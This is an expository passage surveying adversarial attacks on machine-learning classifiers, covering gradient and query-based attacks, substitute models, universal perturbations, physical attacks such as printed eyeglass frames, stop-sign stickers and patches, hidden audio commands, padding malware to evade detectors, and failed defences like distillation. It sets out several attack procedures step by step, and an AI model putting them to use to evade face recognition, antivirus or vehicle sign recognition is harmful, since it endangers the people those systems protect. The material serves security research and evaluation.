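A maxout network is built from units that each output the largest of several weighted sums. Even with a change of 0.25, people can easily read the altered digits, because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. On ImageNet, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, with an ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference that an ordinary image file can store.

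These results support the linear explanation, since there would otherwise be no reason to expect an attack that treats the network as linear to succeed so often. A less linear model, an RBF network that responds only to inputs near a stored pattern, also behaved differently. It still got 55.4% of the altered digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. It was also a poor classifier, and Goodfellow and colleagues could not train deeper versions that were both accurate and resistant. Later researchers proposed rival explanations, and the success of a one-step attack doesn't rule them out.

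### Projected gradient descent

The fast gradient sign method, which takes only one step, left many images correctly classified by larger networks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested it on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. The error rate stayed between 63% and 69% as they raised ε from 2 to 32 brightness steps out of 255.

The remedy is to take many small steps. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) called this the basic iterative method. It is now better known as projected gradient descent, the name used in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). The attacker starts from the original image, or from a random point within ε of it. At each step, the attacker recomputes the gradient, moves every pixel by a small amount α in the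 direction that raises the loss, and returns any pixel now more than ε from its original value to the edge of its range. The 2013 attack on PDF detectors also recomputed the gradient after each step and moved the input back whenever it left the permitted region. After a fixed number of steps, the attacker can start again from another random point and keep the best result.

Kurakin and colleagues set α to one brightness level and used enough steps for a pixel to reach the edge of the range with a few steps to spare. For an ε of 16, this meant 20 steps.

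A one-step attack can fail when the slope of the score difference changes along the step. Suppose that changing one pixel by u makes the cat score minus the dog score equal to 0.02 − u + 10u², and that the limit ε on the change is 0.10. At u = 0 the slope is −1, so the one-step attack raises the pixel by the full 0.10. The difference is then 0.02 − 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.02, the same as at the start, and the label is still cat. An attacker who moves by 0.025 at a time checks the slope again after each step. After two steps u is 0.05, a value the one-step attack skipped, and the difference is 0.02 − 0.05 + 0.025 = −0.005, so the label is dog.

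In a real network this happens in thousands of dimensions at once, and the best direction to change one pixel depends on how the others have changed. Mądry and colleagues found adversarial changes that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, which a single gradient step could not have found. Larger changes resembled that gradient less.

Kurakin and colleagues measured the difference on ImageNet. Inception v3 had a clean accuracy of 78%, and these are its accuracies under three attacks:

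| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely label | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Many steps away from the correct label | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Many steps towards the least likely label | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

When the attack aimed for the least likely label, taking many steps instead of one cut accuracy from 29.5% to 0.7% at the largest bound. But taking many steps away from the correct label did little better than taking one, so the attacker's goal mattered as much as the number of steps. Aiming for the least likely label also produces more striking mistakes. ImageNet has a thousand labels, many of them similar, so an attack that only avoids the correct one may make the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another.

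The contrast was starker for a network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on one-step adversarial examples. At ε = 16, its accuracy was 73.9% against the one-step attack but 1.5% against the iterated one, so testing it with only the one-step attack would have made it look far more robust than it was.

Running an attack for more steps might always find an input with a higher loss, so an evaluator needs some idea of when to stop. Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended far apart and in nearly perpendicular directions, but each time the loss rose quickly and levelled off at much the same value. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. This made projected gradient descent the standard test of a defence. However, the experiment shows only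 what typical runs find, and can't rule out a rare, isolated point with a much higher loss.

### Transfer between networks

All these attacks need the network's weights. Szegedy and colleagues had already noticed that the resulting images often fooled other networks too, and they designed a test to find out whether this depended on shared training data. They split MNIST's 60,000 training images into two halves and trained networks on each. They then altered the test images to fool one network, trained on the first half, and gave them to two others:

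| Change to the test images | Error of a different design, same half | Error of the same design, other half |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools the first network (about 0.06) | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Same direction, enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The two networks in the last column shared no training images, yet the enlarged changes raised the second network's error from about 2% to 43%. The smallest changes transferred poorly because they move an image only just past one network's decision boundary. An image is more likely to transfer if the attacker uses more of the permitted change.

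Goodfellow and colleagues explained transfer by the linear argument. The direction of the change is what matters, and any direction that broadly agrees with the gradient will work, so adversarial examples fill wide regions. If training on the same task always leads to roughly the same underlying linear classifier, those regions overlap. To test this, they gave a linear classifier digits altered to fool a maxout network. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For an RBF network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%. Combining models didn't help much, since twelve maxout networks voting together still had an error rate of 87.9% on examples crafted against only one of them.

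That evidence comes from small images. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, studied five ImageNet networks and found that their gradients were nearly perpendicular to one another. Knowing how to change one network's score was therefore almost no help in changing another's, which contradicts the idea that all the networks share one set of linear weights. Their decision boundaries did align well, which may be why adversarial examples still transferred between them.

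Liu and colleagues took 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly and altered them to fool one network at a time. The other networks misclassified between 61% and 95% of the altered images. The changes averaged about 23 brightness steps per pixel, far more than was needed to make AlexNet label images as ostriches, and changes of less than 2 steps transferred poorly. Similarity in design did not help transfer much. Images crafted against VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 slightly more often than images crafted against the two larger ResNets did.

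It was much harder to make another network give one particular wrong label. Targeted examples crafted against a single network almost never produced the intended label on another. Liu and colleagues found that many more did when crafted against several networks at once, presumably because a change that works on all of them depends less on the quirks of any one.

Kurakin and colleagues found signs that taking more steps causes the same overfitting. They crafted images against one copy of Inception v3, kept the ones that fooled it, and tried them on a second copy that they had trained separately. The one-step images fooled the second copy 56% of the time. Images made with many steps away from the correct label fooled it 46% of the time. Images made with many steps towards the least likely label fooled it only 13% of the time, although this attack was the strongest when the attacker had access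 to the weights.

### Training a substitute

To train a surrogate in the PDF experiments of 2013, the attacker needed a separate collection of real files. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that an attacker with only a few real inputs could generate the rest and have the target label them. They called the surrogate a substitute, and assumed that the attacker sees only the target's chosen label, with no scores:

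1. Collect a small set of typical inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Ask the target to label them.
3. Train a substitute network on those labels.
4. For each image, use the substitute's gradient to find which pixel changes most affect the score of the label that the target gave. Move every pixel by a small amount accordingly, and add the new image to the set.
5. Return to step 2 and repeat several times.
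6. Craft adversarial examples against the finished substitute and submit them to the target.

The fourth step keeps the number of queries manageable by choosing inputs where the substitute's answer is changing, which is where its boundary most needs correcting. Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. Papernot and colleagues also tried querying the target with random noise, but the substitutes learned nothing useful.

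For a realistic test, they used MetaMind, an online service that trained networks for its customers and kept the details hidden. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits and received a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. Starting from 150 other MNIST images, they trained a substitute and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.3. MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the altered images. In a second run, they started from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop's trackpad, and the network still misclassified 78.72% of the altered images.

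The substitutes were poor classifiers. The one trained from trackpad digits classified only 67% of the MNIST test set correctly. In a similar experiment on traffic signs, examples from a substitute with 60% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from substitutes with 71% accuracy. An attacker can use an inaccurate substitute as long as its decision boundaries are in roughly the same places as the target's.

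Papernot and colleagues then attacked digit classifiers that they had trained through Amazon's and Google's services. Using logistic regression, a simple linear model, as the substitute and only 800 queries, they got Amazon's model to misclassify 96.19% of the adversarial examples and Google's 88.94%. Amazon's model was also linear, which helps explain why the attack worked so well on it. A version of the method that extends only a random selection of the images in later rounds reached 97.72% against Google's model with 2,000 queries. A follow-up, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), tested substitutes for several other types of model and found that deep networks and logistic regression both worked for all of them except decision trees.

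The substitute attack also got past some defences that hide a model's gradients, because the attacker uses the substitute's gradients instead. It was less impressive as a threat to large systems, because the targets classified small images and, as Liu and colleagues pointed out, the researchers had supplied the training data themselves. A textbook, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), adds that imitating a large model takes enormous amounts of data and computing, and that only a handful of companies could build a substitute for the language model GPT-3. This matters less to attackers who can use a public model as the substitute, as Liu and colleagues did.

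### Searching by queries

An attacker can also search for an adversarial example by querying the target directly, without a second model. If the target returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient with two queries per input value, one with the value raised slightly and one with it lowered slightly. A single gradient takes 1,568 queries for an MNIST digit and more than 300,000 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. Twenty steps of projected gradient descent on the photograph would take over six million.

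Nudging all the pixels together in a random direction u is far cheaper. The attacker measures the slope along u, multiplies u by that slope, and averages over k directions:

estimated gradient = (1/k) Σ uⱼ · [L(x + huⱼ) − L(x − huⱼ)] / 2h

Here L is the score and h is the size of the nudge. Suppose the first random direction for the four-pixel classifier, whose true slopes are (2, −1, 3, −2), is (1, −1, 1, −1). The slope along it is 8, and multiplying the direction by this slope gives (8, −8, 8, −8). The slope along a second direction, (1, 1, 1, 1), is 2, which gives (2, 2, 2, 2). The average of the two results is (5, −3, 5, −3). The sizes are wrong, but every sign is right, which is enough for an attack that uses only signs. This took four queries, while testing each pixel separately would have taken eight. Two directions usually give a worse estimate than this, and estimates on large images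 are noisy, but an iterated attack can still work with many wrong signs at each step as long as the errors don't all point the same way.

If the target model returns only a label, the attacker can start from an image that already has the label they want. For example, to get a cat photograph labelled as a dog, the attacker blends a real dog photograph towards the cat, halving the remaining distance each time, until the image is only just on the dog side of the boundary. The attacker then tries small random changes and keeps those that bring the image closer to the cat while the model still labels it a dog. Lowd and Meek's attack on spam filters worked in much the same way, but changed words instead of pixels.

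An attacker who trains a substitute model only has to query the target during training, and can then produce any number of adversarial examples without contacting it again. A direct search needs new queries for every image and leaves a long trail of odd, nearly identical ones. But it doesn't rely on examples transferring from a substitute to the target, so the attacker knows that the final image works.

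### One change for many images

The attacks described so far craft a new perturbation for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single perturbation that would fool a deep network on most images. They found one, comparable to a list of innocent words that helps any message get past a linear spam filter.

Their method builds up the perturbation v from a collection of sample images. It starts with v at zero and takes the images in turn. If adding v already changes an image's label, the method moves on to the next image. If not, it computes the smallest addition to v that would change the label, adds it, and shrinks v to the permitted size if it is now too large. It goes through the collection several times, until v changes the labels of the desired share of images.

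Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 sample images to compute one "universal" perturbation for each of six ImageNet networks, changing no pixel value by more than 10 steps out of 255. When they added it to 50,000 other images, it changed the network's label for between 77.8% and 93.7% of them, depending on the network. These figures count every change of label, including on images the network had already mislabeled. For the network CaffeNet, they also compared a universal perturbation with random noise of equal straight-line (L2) size. The universal perturbation changed about 85% of the labels, and the noise changed 10%.

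A perturbation computed from only 500 sample images, fewer than one for each of ImageNet's thousand labels, still changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's answers on new images. A later survey, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), reports a rate of about 50% with 2,000 sample images.

The perturbations also transferred between networks. One computed for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of the labels given by each of the other five networks, and the rate across all pairs ranged from 39% to 74%. An attacker could therefore compute one perturbation on a public network and add it to any picture sent to an unknown network, without querying that network or calculating anything further. The attacker could not choose the new labels, however. On GoogLeNet, most of the altered images received one of a few dominant labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues guessed that these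 labels cover large regions of the space of images.

To explain why one change works on so many images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest adversarial change for each of a large set of images and compared the directions. In a linear classifier with two labels, these directions would all lie along one line. In CaffeNet they varied, but much less than random directions would, and most lay close to a low-dimensional subspace. A random direction from a 100-dimensional version of that subspace changed the labels of nearly 38% of new images, almost four times as many as a random direction from the full space.

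## From 2016: attacks in the physical world and on deployed products

The attacks on image classifiers described so far fed the altered image directly to the network, with every pixel exactly as the attacker had computed it. When the image comes from a camera over a door or behind a windscreen, the attacker can change only what is in front of the camera, and the angle, light and lens also affect the pixels.

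In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial images survive this. They printed ordinary and adversarial photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages by hand with a phone, and used software to crop out each picture. They then gave the results to Inception v3, the network they had attacked. These are its accuracies at ε = 16, with about 100 images per attack:

| Attack | Adversarial images as files | Adversarial images, photographed | Ordinary images, photographed |
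|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Many steps away from the correct label | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Many steps towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

The attack that worked best on image files worked worst on printed images, because iterated attacks rely on fine patterns of pixel values, and printing and photographing the images destroys many of these patterns. The attack did even worse when Kurakin and colleagues kept only images that the network got wrong with at least 80% confidence before printing. The network then classified 87.5% of the photographed least-likely-label images correctly, against 5.1% of the one-step images. In separate tests, changes in brightness and contrast had little effect on the adversarial images, but blur, noise or JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the iterated ones.

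Kurakin and colleagues did not try to account for the effects of the printer or the camera. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes a repeat of their experiment with an attack that accounts for both. The attack calculates the loss from the classifier's outputs on the printed and photographed images, but computes the gradient as if printing and photographing left the images unchanged. With bounds of 2 to 16 brightness steps, accuracy on the photographs fell to zero in many cases.

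### Eyeglass frames against face recognition

In the 2016 paper *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues first attacked a face-recognition network with digital photographs. They changed pixels anywhere on the face and fooled the network every time, with an average change of 1.7 brightness steps. But printing an image and scanning it back in altered each pixel by an average of 22.9 steps, which would obscure such small changes. They therefore confined the changes to the frames of a pair of glasses, about 6.5% of the picture, and let the colours there change as much as necessary.

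To impersonate a person t, the attacker looks for the frame colours r that minimise

Σ loss(x + r, t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

The sum runs over a set of photographs x of the wearer, so that the frames don't depend on one pose. TV, the total variation, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, and keeping it low avoids sharp contrasts that a camera would miss. NPS, the non-printability score, is high for colours that the printer can't produce. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight these two terms against the loss. At each step the attack shifts the frames by up to three pixels and tilts them by up to four degrees, since real glasses move. A wearer who only wants to avoid recognition maximises the loss for their own identity instead.

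Sharif and colleagues printed the frames on glossy paper for about $0.22 a pair and stuck them to real glasses. Three of them wore the glasses in front of two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143:

| Network | Wearer | Photographs in which the wearer avoided recognition | Person impersonated | Photographs in which this worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% |
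| 10 people | B | 97.22% | Wearer C | 88.00% |
| 10 people | C | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% |

Wearer C could fool the smaller network only with larger frames, which covered 10% of the picture. He was the only person in that network's training set who wore glasses, so it had probably learned to associate glasses with him.

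An access-control system would normally reject a match below some level of confidence. With a threshold of 0.85, wearer A passed as Milla Jovovich in 48.48% of photographs, compared with 87.87% without a threshold, and wearer C never passed as Clive Owen. The conditions favoured the attackers, who knew the networks' weights and stood at a fixed distance with a neutral expression, in a room without outside windows.

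Sharif and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial service, without access to its weights. The service returns the three most likely names with scores. They tried batches of randomly coloured glasses and moved the colours towards those that scored best. All four impersonations they attempted succeeded, after an average of between 25 and 134 queries. However, they only altered digital photographs, and nobody wore the glasses.

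*Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021) reports a physical test, using two cameras, of makeup meant to look natural and designed without knowledge of the target network. The face recognition system recognised participants in 1.22% of video frames when they wore this makeup, 33.73% when they wore random makeup and 47.57% when they wore none.

### Expectation over transformation

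Averaging over many photographs made the glasses work in more than one pose. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, turned this idea into a general method called expectation over transformation. The attacker looks for the altered input x′ that maximises

E[log P(target label | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

Here t is a transformation, such as a rotation, a change of distance, dimmer light or camera noise, and E is the average over transformations drawn at random from a range that the attacker chooses. The first term rewards an input that gets the target label under all these conditions. The second keeps it looking like the original x, with λ setting the balance. The attack repeats four steps:

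1. Draw a batch of random transformations.
2. Apply each one to the current input and give the results to the classifier.
3. Compute the gradient for each result, working back through both the classifier and the transformation, and average these gradients.
4. Move the input a small step in the average direction.

If brightening a spot helps the attack from the left and hurts it equally from the right, the two effects cancel in the average. The logarithm also penalises an input that works from only one side. Suppose one pattern gives the target label a probability of 0.99 from the front and 0.02 from each side, while another gives it 0.70 from all three directions. An attack optimised for the front alone favours the first pattern, but expectation over transformation favours the second, because its average log probability is −0.36, compared with −2.61 for the first.

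For a solid object, the attacker chooses the colours of its surface, and the transformation renders the object as a camera would see it from a random position. Each pixel in the rendering is a weighted sum of surface colours, so the gradient is easy to compute. Athalye and colleagues also added random colour errors to the transformation, because their 3D printer did not reproduce colours exactly.

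"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" describes a 3D-printed turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a 3D-printed baseball designed to be classified as an espresso. Each was photographed 100 times from many viewpoints. Inception v3 labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave it some other wrong label in 16, and recognised it in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59, gave it some other wrong label in 31, and recognised it in 10. It had recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time.

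With this method, a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger perturbation. For example, an image that must withstand rotation, movement and changes of size needs more alteration than one that must withstand only rotation.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Road signs are harder to attack than objects in a room with fixed lighting, because the car's distance and angle to the sign keep changing. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) used an attack that also averages over viewing conditions. They included real photographs of signs as well as simulated changes, since a simulation can miss physical effects.

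An attacker can't alter the background behind a sign, so the researchers restricted the changes to patches of its surface. To find the best places, they first ran the attack on the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels, and noted where the changes were concentrated. They then recomputed the pattern for those areas and printed it as black and white stickers that resembled graffiti.

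"Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification" (2018) used black and white stickers to make a classifier read a real stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. The attack worked from all 15 positions tested, at distances of 5 to 40 feet. In a second test, a phone filmed the sign from a car approaching at up to 20 mph. The classifier read the speed limit in 84.8% of the frames checked (every tenth one). Stickers shaped like the words "LOVE" and "HATE" worked from only two-thirds of the 15 positions.

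Eykholt and colleagues had trained the classifier themselves, knew its weights, and cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. With rougher automatic cropping, the share of pictures labelled as the speed limit fell to about 70%, although 90% still got some wrong label. A car also needs a detector, a model that finds the sign in the scene before the classifier labels it. Early tests found that adversarial signs did not fool detectors. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, still cited those tests as evidence that such signs posed no danger to detectors, but it also described newer attacks that worked on them.

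### A patch for any scene

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) designed a round sticker to make a classifier output "toaster" whatever else was in view. They did not try to disguise the sticker as part of an existing object. They designed it using expectation over transformation, averaging over different photographs as well as positions, sizes and rotations of the sticker. The sticker resembles a universal perturbation, except that it changes one part of the picture heavily instead of every pixel slightly.

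When Brown and colleagues showed the network VGG16 a banana on a table, it gave the label "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put the printed sticker beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster", with 99% confidence. The sticker worked much better than a picture of a real toaster. Their explanation is that a classifier must give one label to a picture that may contain several things, so it learns to label the most prominent one, and the attack can produce a pattern more prominent to the network than any real object.

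The sticker transferred only weakly to a phone app it wasn't designed for, and had to fill much of the picture to work. Still, an attacker can make such a sticker without knowing where it will be used, and share the file for others to print. Brown and colleagues pointed out that many systems run without anyone checking each input, and that anyone who noticed the sticker might think it was art.

### Hidden commands in speech

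By 2016 researchers had made sounds that people hear as unintelligible noise but that phones recognise as voice commands. Carlini and Wagner showed in *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) that changes a listener would hardly notice could make a speech recogniser transcribe an ordinary recording as any phrase the attacker chose.

Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a network that divides a recording into 50 slices per second and gives each slice a probability for every letter and for a blank. The program then merges repeated letters and removes the blanks, so that "a a b – – b" becomes "abb". Many sequences of slices produce the same phrase, and the loss takes all of them into account. An attacker who has the network's weights can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the sound itself. Carlini and Wagner limited the loudness of the change and searched for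 a change that produced the phrase, then lowered the limit and searched again until they could no longer find one.

They tried 10 phrases on each of 100 recordings and got the exact wording every time. On average, the added sound was 31 decibels quieter than the recording, so its peak was about a thirty-fifth as high. They could also make the recogniser transcribe classical music as speech, but this took a somewhat louder change, 20 decibels quieter than the music. Making it transcribe nothing was easier, with a change more than 45 decibels quieter than the recording. A single gradient step was not enough to produce a chosen phrase, however, so the idea that networks behave almost linearly explains less about speech than about images.

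None of these recordings still worked after being played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone. Carlini and Wagner could use expectation over transformation to make them withstand some added noise, but the change had to be about 10 decibels louder. To withstand MP3 compression, it had to be about 15 decibels louder. They expected later attacks to work through the air, as had happened with images, but their own attack required delivering the sound file directly.

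### Adding bytes to Windows malware

A malware detector reads exactly the file the attacker sends, with no camera or loudspeaker in between. As with PDF files, the safest change is to add content that doesn't affect what the file does.

Biggio described several such attacks by his group in his 2025 keynote. One target was MalConv, a network that reads all the raw bytes of a Windows program. An attacker who has the network's weights can reserve space in the file and use the gradient to choose which bytes to put there. A few bytes of padding were enough to evade detection.

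Another attack needs only the detector's output. It copies sections from harmless programs into the malware, queries the detector, and keeps and recombines the additions that lower the score most, while penalizing increases in file size. Spammers used a similar method when they added innocent words to their messages. Even small additions got the malware past leading research detectors.

Biggio's group also tried these files on commercial antivirus products through VirusTotal, a website that scans a file with many such products. To the group's surprise, the attack worked against some, including products from companies that the analyst firm Gartner ranks as leaders. This is direct evidence that products on sale have the weakness. But an antivirus program installed on a computer may also watch what a file does when it runs, and the added bytes don't change that behavior.

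### Who needs an invisible change?

By 2018 some researchers doubted that the usual experiments had much to do with real attackers. Justin Gilmer and colleagues examined the situations that papers used to justify studying tiny perturbations. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) summarises their findings that no realistic situation required an imperceptible change and that in many situations a simpler attack would work. For example, someone who wants drivers to miss a stop sign can cover it or take it down.

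In 2022, Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues made the related objection that real attackers do not compute gradients. Companies seemed to agree. *Ares* (Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues, 2022) cites a small industry survey in which most organisations knew about adversarial examples but had no tools for dealing with them, and one remark was that the subject "looks futuristic". The paper adds that outsiders rarely have white-box access, because companies keep their models behind ordinary network security.

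Evtimov and colleagues had unusual evidence on this because they examined deployed systems with millions of users and had full access to the code and models. They concluded that unsophisticated attacks were more likely than adversarial examples and just as hard to stop. Many of the weaknesses they found were in the code that combined several models. For instance, if one model failed to reject an invalid input, the next would process an input it wasn't designed for. Even with complete knowledge of a system, they seldom broke it on the first attempt, so they recommended cutting off users who send several suspicious inputs in a row.

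The objection to imperceptible changes is persuasive. The glasses, graffiti stickers and toaster patch all worked better because they were visible. But allowing changes of any size makes defense harder. Attackers also don't need gradients to exploit the same weakness. Spammers got past trained filters with misspellings and borrowed words long before anyone published a gradient attack, and the antivirus products missed files that an attacker could make by trial and error. Gradients mainly help evaluators find a model's worst errors before someone else stumbles on them.

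### Tests on real cars

Attacks on traffic sign recognition can have very different results on a single model and on a product. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs, made without access to the car's model, consistently fooled one commercial car's recognition system in real driving. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at a security conference in February 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four car models from leading US brands. They used stickers from earlier papers that were meant to make a car miss a stop sign or a 25 mph sign.

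The stickers had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, and worked every time in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers tested transfer between research models. Wang and colleagues had first checked their copies of the attacks on the research models and got success rates close to the published ones or higher, so poor copies can't explain the gap.

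Wang and colleagues found a likely reason. Once a car has detected a sign, it keeps the sign and its location in memory until it has driven past, however long that takes. To hide a sign, the stickers must therefore work at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are 20 such moments and the stickers succeed at each with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. When Wang and colleagues accounted for this memory, some attacks with published success rates of 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even with white-box access.

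The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one detection is enough. If a fake sign had a 10% chance of being detected at each of 20 moments, the car would detect it at least once about 88% of the time. Evtimov and colleagues mention a cruder version, in which researchers made a car stop or leave its lane by projecting pictures of stop signs, pedestrians and lane markings onto and around the road.

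Studies from 2026 also give mixed results. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites attacks that made a detector miss more than 70% of objects but had no effect on the complete driving system, which also tracks objects and plans a route. It also cites patches on the road that made a lane-keeping system leave its lane before a driver could react. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports that camouflage on a 1:18 scale model car succeeded 66% to 73% of the time, which was less often than in simulation.

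*Beyond Crash* (2026) went further and aimed to control where a vehicle goes. The researchers showed a test vehicle a series of patches on a phone screen, each designed to make it steer left, right or straight ahead. Although its instructions were to drive straight on, the vehicle followed the whole series of turns in both environments they tried.

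## 2016 to 2020: why most published defences failed

As attacks on image classifiers improved, researchers began to publish defences. From 2016 to 2020, developers typically reported that their defence stopped existing attacks, and other researchers soon got past it with an attack designed for that defence.

### Defensive distillation

Distillation began as a way to shrink networks. An engineer trains a large network, records the probability it gives to every label for each training image, and trains a smaller network to reproduce those probabilities. The probabilities carry more information than the labels. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", from which the smaller network can learn that the two digits can look alike.

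Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned this into a defence by giving both networks the same design. The last step of a classifier, called the softmax, turns its raw scores z into probabilities:

probability of label i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The temperature T is normally 1, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. Defensive distillation has four steps:

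1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record its probabilities for every training image at that temperature.
3. Train a second network on those probabilities, also at that temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

A high temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to the input. Papernot and colleagues expected the second network's weights to preserve this smoothness after the temperature went back to 1, and they measured input gradients up to 10³⁰ times smaller than before. They tested the defence with one attack, which changes a few pixels by a lot, and tried to get each of 100 images classified as each of the nine wrong labels. At a temperature of 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed.

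### Why the gradient disappeared

In their 2016 paper, Carlini and Wagner traced the tiny gradients to the softmax. During training at a temperature of 100, the softmax divides every score by 100, so the network learns to produce scores about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of an image's scores added up to an average of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. Once the temperature is back at 1, the softmax no longer shrinks these scores.

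Suppose the correct label's score leads the runner-up's by 5. The softmax gives the runner-up a probability of about 0.7%, and a small change to the image raises or lowers it measurably. If every score is 100 times larger, the lead is 500 and the runner-up's probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷. That is too small for the 32-bit numbers these networks use, so the computer stores zero. The gradient is also computed as zero, and an attack that follows it never changes the image. But multiplying every score by 100 does not change which score is highest, so the decision boundary does not move and the same adversarial examples still exist.

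This effect is called gradient masking. Dividing the scores by the temperature again before the softmax restores the L-BFGS attack of 2013 but not the fast gradient sign method, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. They also trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The original attack failed more often as the temperature rose, but the size of the change their own attack needed had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

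### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner's attack uses the raw scores Z and ignores the probabilities. To give an image x the wrong label t, it looks for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The first term keeps the change small. The second compares the target label's score with the highest of the other scores. If the cat score is 4, the dog score is 1 and the target is dog, f is 3, and the attack can lower it by raising the dog score or lowering the cat score. The number κ is the confidence margin. With κ = 0, f stops falling once the dog score matches the cat score, so the attack can then improve only by shrinking the change. With κ = 20, f keeps falling until the dog score leads by 20.

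The constant c sets the balance between the two terms, and the attack searches for the smallest value that works. It writes each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searches over w, which keeps every pixel between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of f on an ordinary MNIST network. When they aimed for the hardest wrong label, one version that used probabilities succeeded on only 18% of images, while the score-based version they used for the attack succeeded on all of them.

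They also built versions for the L0 and L∞ distances. All three found an adversarial example for every image they tried, on both ordinary and distilled networks. These are the average changes needed to reach a randomly chosen wrong label:

| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels changed) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
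| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Distillation made attackers change CIFAR-10 pictures almost twice as much by two of the measures, but the changes were still too small to see.

Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They crafted MNIST images against an ordinary network and gave them to a distilled one. Few of the images transferred when the confidence margin, κ, was small, but nearly all did at κ = 40. Between two ordinary networks, κ = 20 was enough. Biggio noted in his 2025 keynote that Papernot and colleagues' own substitute attack also got past distillation. According to the 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, Papernot and colleagues later extended distillation to deal with its numerical instability.

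### Ten detectors

Some researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten such detectors from the first seven papers on the subject. Three detectors used a neural network, and three looked for unusual patterns with principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which images vary. Two used other statistical tests, and two checked whether the label stayed the same when the image was blurred or the network was randomly changed.

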